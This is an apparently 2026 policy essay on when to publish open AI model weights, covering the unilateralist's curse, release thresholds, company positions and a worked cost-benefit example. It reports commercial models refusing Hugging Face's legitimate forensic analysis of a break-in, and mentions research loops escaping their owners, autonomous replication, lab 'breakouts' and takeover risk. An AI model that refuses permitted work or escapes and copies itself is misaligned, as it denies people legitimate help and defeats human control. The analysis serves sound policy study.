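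He thinks the curse is most serious where society has no such protections, and he names rare but extreme disasters, weakly regulated areas, and new technologies. His example of the first is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, which scientists approved with the same internal reviews they used for ordinary experiments. In 2016 he wrote that future AI would belong to all three groups. Ten years later, this looks like a good description of outsiders running research loops with open models. No later stage checks what a hobbyist's loop produces before it reaches the internet, and the new American laws put their heavier duties only on large companies.

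*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, another forum post, attacks the mathematics instead of the history. In the basic model every actor goes ahead whenever their own estimate looks good. A rational actor would also ask when the decision makes any difference, and it does so only if everyone else has held back. Suppose a step is as likely to be good as bad, and each of n people gets a private impression that is right with probability p. If everyone simply follows their impression, a person with a favourable one should reason that, in the only case that matters, the other n − 1 impressions were unfavourable. The chance that the step is good is then

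1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ (1 − p))^(n − 2))

With five people and impressions that are right 75% of the time, this comes to 1 ÷ 28, or under 4%, so a rational person holds back. But if everybody reasons this way and always holds back, a person can no longer infer the others' impressions from their silence, and should trust their own judgement and act.

A group can reduce the curse if each person with a favourable impression acts on it only some of the time. With fifteen people who want to act if the step is more likely good than bad, the best share is about 15%. The chance that somebody takes a bad step is then about 43%, against 99% if they all follow their impressions. Unlike in the original model, this chance does not approach 100% as the group grows. However, the group misses a good step about 18% of the time. A simple majority vote among the same fifteen would be wrong less than 2% of the time,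 so voting works better than deciding separately, even with this adjustment.

The post cites jury experiments and a study of federal auctions in which people or firms did reason roughly like this. That is encouraging about careful actors, but it helps little with the worst-actor argument, which concerns people who don't ask what others think. Having many rational holders of a model does not offset one who has never considered the question.

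Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse of the curse, in which any one actor can block a good step. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, sometimes because it honestly misjudges the common good. The same formula applies with the sign of the value reversed. Suppose five regulators must all approve the release of an open model, and the release would be good, with a value of +1 in the units used earlier. Each regulator wrongly refuses with probability 0.159, so the chance that at least one refuses is 58%. This is the same as the chance that at least one of five actors, each able to act alone, would take an equally bad step. If a majority of the five regulators decided instead, the chance of a wrong refusal would be about 3%.

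The strongest reason to think the curse proves too much is that it also applies to the remedy. Someone who fears reckless actors may want to give many people a veto over releases, but each additional veto makes it more likely that a useful model is blocked. Similarly, if a treaty against releasing dangerous open models needed every capable country to join, one country could spoil it by staying out, and the more countries it needed, the more likely this would be.

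### The objections side by side

The last column of this table is a judgement on the evidence up to October 2026.

| Objection | What it needs to be true | Current evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories get there first | They control their own models, and their lead is large enough in ability for a warning to produce a defence | Weak. The lead is months long, progress has sped up without exploding, and laboratory control failed repeatedly in 2026 |
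| A slowdown at the laboratories buys time | Open developers slow down too, or people use the time for defences that don't depend on stronger AI | Unclear. Open developers copy the leaders to an unknown extent, and pauses so far have lasted weeks |
| Compute decides | No cheap new method appears, and the harm requires frontier ability | Strong for runaway improvement, weak for a gain in one dangerous skill |
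| Controlled models can defend | Defenders are stronger, may legally act in time, and have no field in which one loss is enough | Fair for cybersecurity, poor for biology, untested against a system that copies itself |
| The worst actor is a laboratory | Laboratories account for most of the total risk | Plausible. The best-documented breakouts came from laboratories, but nobody counts outsiders' failures |
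| Restriction concentrates power | Open models really do spread power, and resilience can replace restriction | Mixed. Companies have tried to reserve AI research for themselves, and governments have invested little in resilience |
| The curse has mostly done good | The step is reversible, or later checks catch mistakes | Strong for most of history, weak for published weights |
| Rational actors escape the curse | Everyone who could act allows for the others' silence | Some support from juries and auctions, none for careless users |

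## How to decide on a particular release

A developer who accepts the worst-actor argument still has to decide how capable a model must be before they stop publishing weights. One AI safety researcher said in 2025 that open release probably becomes harmful once models can make algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast, or once they are capable of autonomous replication and adaptation.

### Where to draw the line

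The researcher drew the line at speeding up progress by 1.5 times, which means getting a year's worth of better algorithms in eight months, while accepting that open models below that line could do terrible harm. By this rough estimate, open models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic. The researcher still guessed that publishing them would do more good than harm, because outsiders can study and retrain open models in ways that closed models don't allow. Their safety research might reduce a much larger risk, an AI takeover, which the researcher put at roughly 30%. Even so, the researcher called such a release a unilateral and aggressive act, and declined to campaign for or against it.

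The balance of benefits and risks changes once a model can do AI research, because releasing it then helps many more people advance general capabilities. One commenter doubted the benefits of releasing even models that can't do AI research, because they found little sign that safety researchers used the largest open models of the time. Those researchers mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that is still true, a developer could give outside researchers most of what they need by publishing a small model and keeping the large one private.

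The figure of 1.5 is hard to apply because it depends on who is using the model. Going by METR's figures, AI alone had sped up progress at Anthropic roughly 1.8 times. If open models reached the same ability four to seven months later, some would pass 1.5 in the first half of 2027. But Anthropic has enormous compute, and a hobbyist with one processor would still be extremely slow even when working 1.5 times as fast. A developer should therefore ask how much the model would speed up the best-equipped people who would depend on it, such as a start-up with a few hundred million dollars of compute. Nobody can measure that in the weeks before a launch, since METR spent longer than that inside Anthropic and still got a wide range. The developer has to rely on tests like those in the earlier checklist instead.

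A rival proposal is to stop releasing models openly before they can fully replicate themselves. Replication requires several skills in a row, so small improvements in each compound quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a system must complete five steps to set up a working copy and manages each one 70% of the time. It completes all five about 17% of the time. If users fine-tune the model after release and raise each step to 90%, it completes all five 59% of the time. A developer who waits until a model passes the whole test may already have published one that was a few weeks of fine-tuning away from passing. The drawback of stopping early is that some harmless models stay private.

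Training compute is probably most useful for deciding which models need thorough testing. Some people would use it instead of either line, because a test at launch misses the abilities that users draw out later, whereas training compute is a fixed number that the developer knows. But compute misses those later gains too, as the cheap fine-tuning of Qwen3.6-35B showed, and a fixed limit allows more capable models every year as developers learn to do more with the same compute. The decision to publish should depend on how the model does after the testers have fine-tuned it themselves, with some allowance for what others will add.

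### What companies and governments had committed to by autumn 2026

No company or government seems to have adopted a limit on AI research ability for open models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the safety policies in which developers promise extra safeguards when a model crosses a stated threshold. Nearly all of these policies have thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some developers also name automated AI research as a threat, and Anthropic has a threshold for it, but its models are closed. Zhang adds that government bodies recognise withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear mechanism for acting on it.

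Meta may come closer than most. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and the newly added area of loss of control. Meta says it applies the same standards whether it publishes a model, sells access to it or keeps it closed. A research loop that escaped its owner could count as loss of control, but loss of control could also happen in other ways, so it is a broader concern than research ability.

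Without a common standard, the most permissive company sets the level of risk for everyone. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compares two decisions from May 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek published, with minimal restrictions, an update to its open model R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but nobody outside the companies could check. The paper proposes a tiered system in which most models stay open, credentialed researchers can download the riskier ones, and others can experiment with those only in a controlled environment, without access to the weights.

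In July 2026, an argument over a Chinese model led companies to state their positions. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 alarmed Silicon Valley by approaching American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of copying American research. Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and others responded with an open letter on 24 July, and Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories that day. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend. Both mostly sell closed models.

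Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It replies that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that wider access lets more people find faults. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" but doesn't say when, or at what level of research ability, a restriction would no longer be premature. It lists "self-improving models" among the benefits, though the signatories seem to mean models that a business keeps improving for its own purposes.

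Anthropic did not sign the letter, and its head, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, in every country including China. He also disputes the letter's claim about defenders, arguing that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences take years even when everything goes well.

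Both sides think a general ban would be a mistake, but they disagree about whether a developer should have to show that a model is safe enough before publishing it. Neither side mentions automated AI research, although a test for alignment risks might cover part of the danger. Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten that Anthropic's statement is ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and supporting only harmless models might by then exclude the best open ones.

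One proposal in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off its customers in a crisis. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, it exempts open weights because nobody can switch them off. Developers of the kind of model that is hardest to control would therefore have the fewest duties under the bill.

### The remedies when developers compete

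Since there is no agreed limit, each developer has to judge its own case, which is how the unilateralist's curse arises. Bostrom and colleagues propose sharing information, raising one's own bar for release and deferring to the group, but these remedies are harder to apply when the actors are competitors.

Developers could share test results, such as how much fine-tuning improved a model's research ability and whether agents broke their rules. Bostrom and colleagues warn that sharing information can itself be dangerous, which was Anthropic's reason for withholding much of METR's evidence. A body such as CAISI could avoid part of this problem by testing every developer's model and telling each developer how its model compares, without passing on the methods. People who see the same evidence may still disagree about whether to publish.

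A developer can **raise its own bar** for publishing without communicating with its rivals, by treating the fact that they haven't published as evidence against doing so. With four actors, the best shared threshold is to act only when one's estimate of a step's value is above 1, rather than above 0. This lowers the chance that any of them takes a harmful step worth −1 from 50% to 9%, while the chance that at least one takes a good step worth +1 falls only from nearly 100% to 94%.

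Competition undermines this remedy. If three of the four developers raise their bars and the fourth doesn't, the chance that someone takes the harmful step is 21%, more than twice what it would be if all four did. The fourth developer also gets the customers and the praise for being open, so the others have a reason to lower their bars again.

Rivals' decisions not to release may also be weaker evidence of danger than the model assumes. Many of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected developers to hold back to avoid helping competitors, and if that is a rival's only reason, its restraint is no evidence of danger. A developer can learn from rivals' restraint only if it knows the reason for it, and their published safety policies are a rough guide to that.

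The third remedy is to **let the group decide**, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". They show that even an absurd rule, such as letting only the tallest person who could take the step decide, removes the group's tendency to act too often. The equivalent for AI would be one designated body deciding for everybody. A majority vote is better, since one person's extreme error cannot decide the outcome. If nobody can organise a vote, each actor can go ahead only if they believe a majority would approve. A developer could apply this rule on its own by showing its results to safety staff at other organisations and asking whether they would publish.

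It isn't obvious who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues mention including people the action affects who couldn't take it themselves, and people who never developed the ability because they thought it unwise. They also doubt whether to include someone who intends to act whatever the result. In AI, that would mean deciding whether the public and laboratories that keep their models closed should vote, and what to do about a company that has promised its customers it will always release open weights.

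More people may also be able to act than anyone thinks. Until the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War. An agreement among the five best-known open developers would have the same weakness if a sixth could catch up.

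Agreements between competitors can harm everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, where other people are better off if the bosses find it hard to cooperate. Companies that agree not to publish free models would also be protecting the price of the models they sell. Their agreement would be easier to justify if it covered only models above a stated level of ability and an outside body did the testing. A group of scientific journals made a similar agreement, at least on paper, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons. The journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and to seek outside advice on them.

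### How much a release adds

A developer may reply that holding back achieves nothing, because anyone dangerous can get a similar model elsewhere. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns this into a calculation. The paper models a laboratory that already has a dual-use model, one with both useful and harmful applications, and that can choose between four policies:

- Controlled access, in which the laboratory runs the model on its own servers or lets in approved users.
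- A defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model early and everyone else gets the weights later.
- Open weights with safeguards, which skilled users can remove.
- Open weights with minimal restrictions.

Commey divides the people affected into sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, opportunistic ones who use whatever is easily available, and defenders. If the laboratory withholds the model, each group may still obtain a substitute by theft, by copying a hosted model's answers or by waiting for somebody else's release. The model assumes that a substitute arrives at a constant average rate, λ, so the chance of having one after t years is

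1 − e^(−λt)

If the laboratory publishes immediately, everyone has the model, so the release adds the remaining chance, e^(−λt), multiplied by how useful the model is to that group. The table uses Commey's illustrative rates and treats the model as equally useful to everyone.

| Group | Substitutes a year (λ) | Has one within a year | Share of the ability that release adds at one year |
|---|---|---|---|
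| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic users | About 0 | About 0% | About 100% |

Releasing a model helps sophisticated adversaries less than it helps defenders, because more of those adversaries would have found another way to get the capability. Withholding it mainly delays people who have no other way, including many defenders. Opportunistic users are the least likely to have an alternative, so they gain nearly the full capability from a release. The release is good if the defenders' gain outweighs the harm done by both kinds of adversary, plus any permanent loss.

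The ranking of the groups can also reverse. If defenders find substitutes quickly, at a rate of 1.5, and adversaries slowly, at 0.2, release adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries as to the defenders. Nobody has measured these rates for a real model. Commey assumes them for illustration and says they can't be derived from lead-time figures, because an open model that matches an old closed one on a test may still be useless to a small hospital.

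With the paper's baseline figures, the defender-first window ranks first, followed by open weights with safeguards, controlled access and minimally restricted weights. Commey then varied thirteen inputs across 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open weights ranked first in 44% of them, the defender-first window in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares aren't probabilities, and they depend on the range of inputs. Controlled access ranked first in 8% of cases with the narrowest range and 32% with the widest. A single result cited in support of a release therefore mostly reflects the assumptions of the person citing it.

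A window works only if defenders finish their work before the adversaries get a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ, the chance of this for a window of τ years is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. With the baseline values (μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95), a one-year window succeeds 70% of the time. With slow defenders (0.5) and fast adversaries (4), the chance is 11%, and even an endless window would not raise it to 12%. A promise to give defenders six months means little without evidence that they can use them.

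Commey doesn't apply the model to AI research, so what follows is an extension of it. In AI research, the sophisticated actors are well-funded start-ups and state laboratories. Most of them can already pay for closed models or train their own, so an open release adds little to what they can do. The careless small actors correspond to Commey's opportunistic users. They can run a loop on a rented closed model, as Karpathy's users do, but the provider can cut them off, which nobody can do once they have an open research model.

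But small actors' rate of finding a substitute is above zero, because other developers also publish. If comparable open models appear every four months on average, λ is 3 per year, and 95% of small actors will have one within a year. The release then adds only 5% of the ability at one year, but 37% at four months. The four-month figure matters more if people would use those months to prepare. The calculation also assumes that groups obtain substitutes independently, but everyone can get the same one on the same day from a single foreign release.

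Someone who can download a model may not be able to run it. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July and recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI processors) to run it. Hardly any careless hobbyists can do that, so the release adds much less for them than the table suggests, at least until somebody publishes a smaller model trained on K3's output.

### A worked decision

Suppose a company has a model that runs on one large processor and must decide whether to publish its weights this month. The figures in this example are invented, except the benchmark scores of real models.

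The company first checks whether outsiders could run the research loop. The model scores 34 on PostTrainBench at launch and 46 after the company's staff fine-tune it on successful research runs. Users might add another ten points within a year, which would take it past 51.1, the score of the official post-trained versions, so the company assumes that outsiders will be able to do real research with it. If the fine-tuned model had scored 20, the company could have moved on to other dangers, such as hacking.

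Next, the company considers what people could use instead of its model. The best comparable open model scores 36, and the company expects a rival to match its model with an open release in six months. It estimates that 2,000 people a year would run the loop with a model that good, and that one in ten of them would do so without any oversight. That makes 200 uncontrolled attempts over the next year if the company publishes now, and 100 if it waits and the rival publishes in six months.

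Most models of this kind are probably harmless on one processor. The company estimates a 2% chance that models at this level are dangerous when ordinary users run them. If they are, it estimates that each attempt has a 1% chance of doing lasting harm that others fail to prevent. In that case, 200 attempts have an 87% chance of causing the harm and 100 attempts have a 63% chance. The release is responsible only for the difference, which is 23 percentage points after rounding. Multiplying this by the 2% chance that the models are dangerous gives an added risk of about 0.46%.

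If the harm would cost $100 billion, the expected cost of the release is $464 million. Having the model six months earlier is worth $600 million to users, at $1.2 billion a year. Publishing is therefore only slightly better than keeping the model private. The table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

| Estimate that changes | Expected harm the release adds | Benefit it adds | Better than keeping it private? |
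|---|---|---|---|
| None | $464 million | $600 million | Yes |
| 20 uncontrolled attempts a year | $173 million | $600 million | Yes |
| 2,000 uncontrolled attempts a year | Under $1 million | $600 million | Yes |
| 4% chance that the models are dangerous | $928 million | $600 million | No |
| No substitute for a year | $1.7 billion | $1.2 billion | No |
| Defences halve the danger of each attempt after six months | $768 million | $600 million | No |
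| The harm would cost $10 trillion | $46 billion | $600 million | No |

The number of reckless users doesn't change the decision in this example. With thousands of attempts, harm is almost certain if the models are dangerous, but the rival's release would cause it anyway six months later. With very few attempts, harm is unlikely with or without this release. The added harm is largest between these extremes, at $500 million, which is still less than the benefit.

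The chance that the models are dangerous matters far more. The decision changes when that chance passes about 2.6%, and nobody could distinguish 2% from 3% on present evidence. The remedies for the curse are useful here. Suppose the company shows its results to four outside teams, and they put the chance at 3%, 4%, 6% and 10%. The company's own estimate is the lowest of the five. The median is 4%, which is above the threshold, so a company that deferred to the group would not publish.

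The value of waiting depends on what people do with the time. In the row on defences, cloud companies learn within six months to recognise runaway loops, which makes every later attempt half as dangerous. Publishing now lets 100 attempts happen before those defences are ready. Waiting is worth much less if nobody would use the six months to build them.

The company could also sell access to the model on its own servers, watch how customers use it, and publish the weights once a substitute exists. If hosted access gave users $400 million of benefit over the six months and added almost no risk, it would be better than publishing at once, which is worth $136 million ($600 million minus $464 million). Publishing at once would be better only if the chance that the models are dangerous were below about 0.9%. On the starting estimates, the company should therefore offer hosted access first and spend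 money on finding out whether the model is dangerous.

Money is a poor measure of loss of control. If the worst outcome is a permanent loss of human control rather than an expensive accident, the benefits in this example justify a release only if the chance of danger is tiny. Even if we value that loss at $10 trillion, as in the last row of the table, the chance must be about 0.03% or less.

### Common mistakes

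Some developers look only at their own release, which can mislead them in either direction. If the company in the example ignores substitutes, it attributes $1.7 billion of expected harm to its release, which adds $464 million. Counting substitutes can be just as misleading. If every developer publishes because it expects a rival to do so within six months, the expectation comes true only because they all reason this way. In the example, each developer can show that its own release does more good than harm. But if they had all held back for a year, the world would have avoided $1.7 billion in expected harm, and users would have lost $1.2 billion in benefits. Better information alone won't solve this, because every developer's estimate may already be right. The solution requires an agreement or a law that covers them all.

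A release also helps other developers build substitutes sooner. DeepSeek published six smaller models along with R1 in January 2025, and Commey thinks the release shortened any advantage that American laboratories could have gained by withholding their own models. A developer who counts only the direct users of its weights misses those who use them to train other models.

Testing only at launch is another mistake, because a model keeps gaining ability after release. Later tests can't bring the weights back, but their results can be used to warn defenders and to decide whether to publish the next model. Commey suggests listing in advance what would reopen the decision, such as new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, signs that users have removed the safeguards, or a failure to deliver promised defences. A good result at launch is also weaker evidence than a bad one.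 Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe."

Withholding open models can hinder defenders, which people who worry about these models tend to overlook. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, its staff needed AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. Commercial models refused, apparently because their safeguards misclassified the attack commands as an attempt to do harm. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence in-house. Commey notes that this doesn't show that open weights would have prevented the attack, or how often such refusals happen.

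Withholding a model's weights also hinders safety research, since outsiders cannot examine the inside of a model they only reach through a server. A developer can reduce this problem by giving selected researchers access to the internals without putting the weights online. For models too dangerous to publish, thezvi recommends this option but warns that the weights could still get out. Developers also have a financial reason to overstate the danger of publishing, because a closed model brings in subscriptions, and a financial reason to understate it, because a popular open model attracts customers for their other products. An outside reviewer should therefore ask for the estimates behind any decision to publish or withhold, starting with the chance that the model is dangerous when ordinary people use it.
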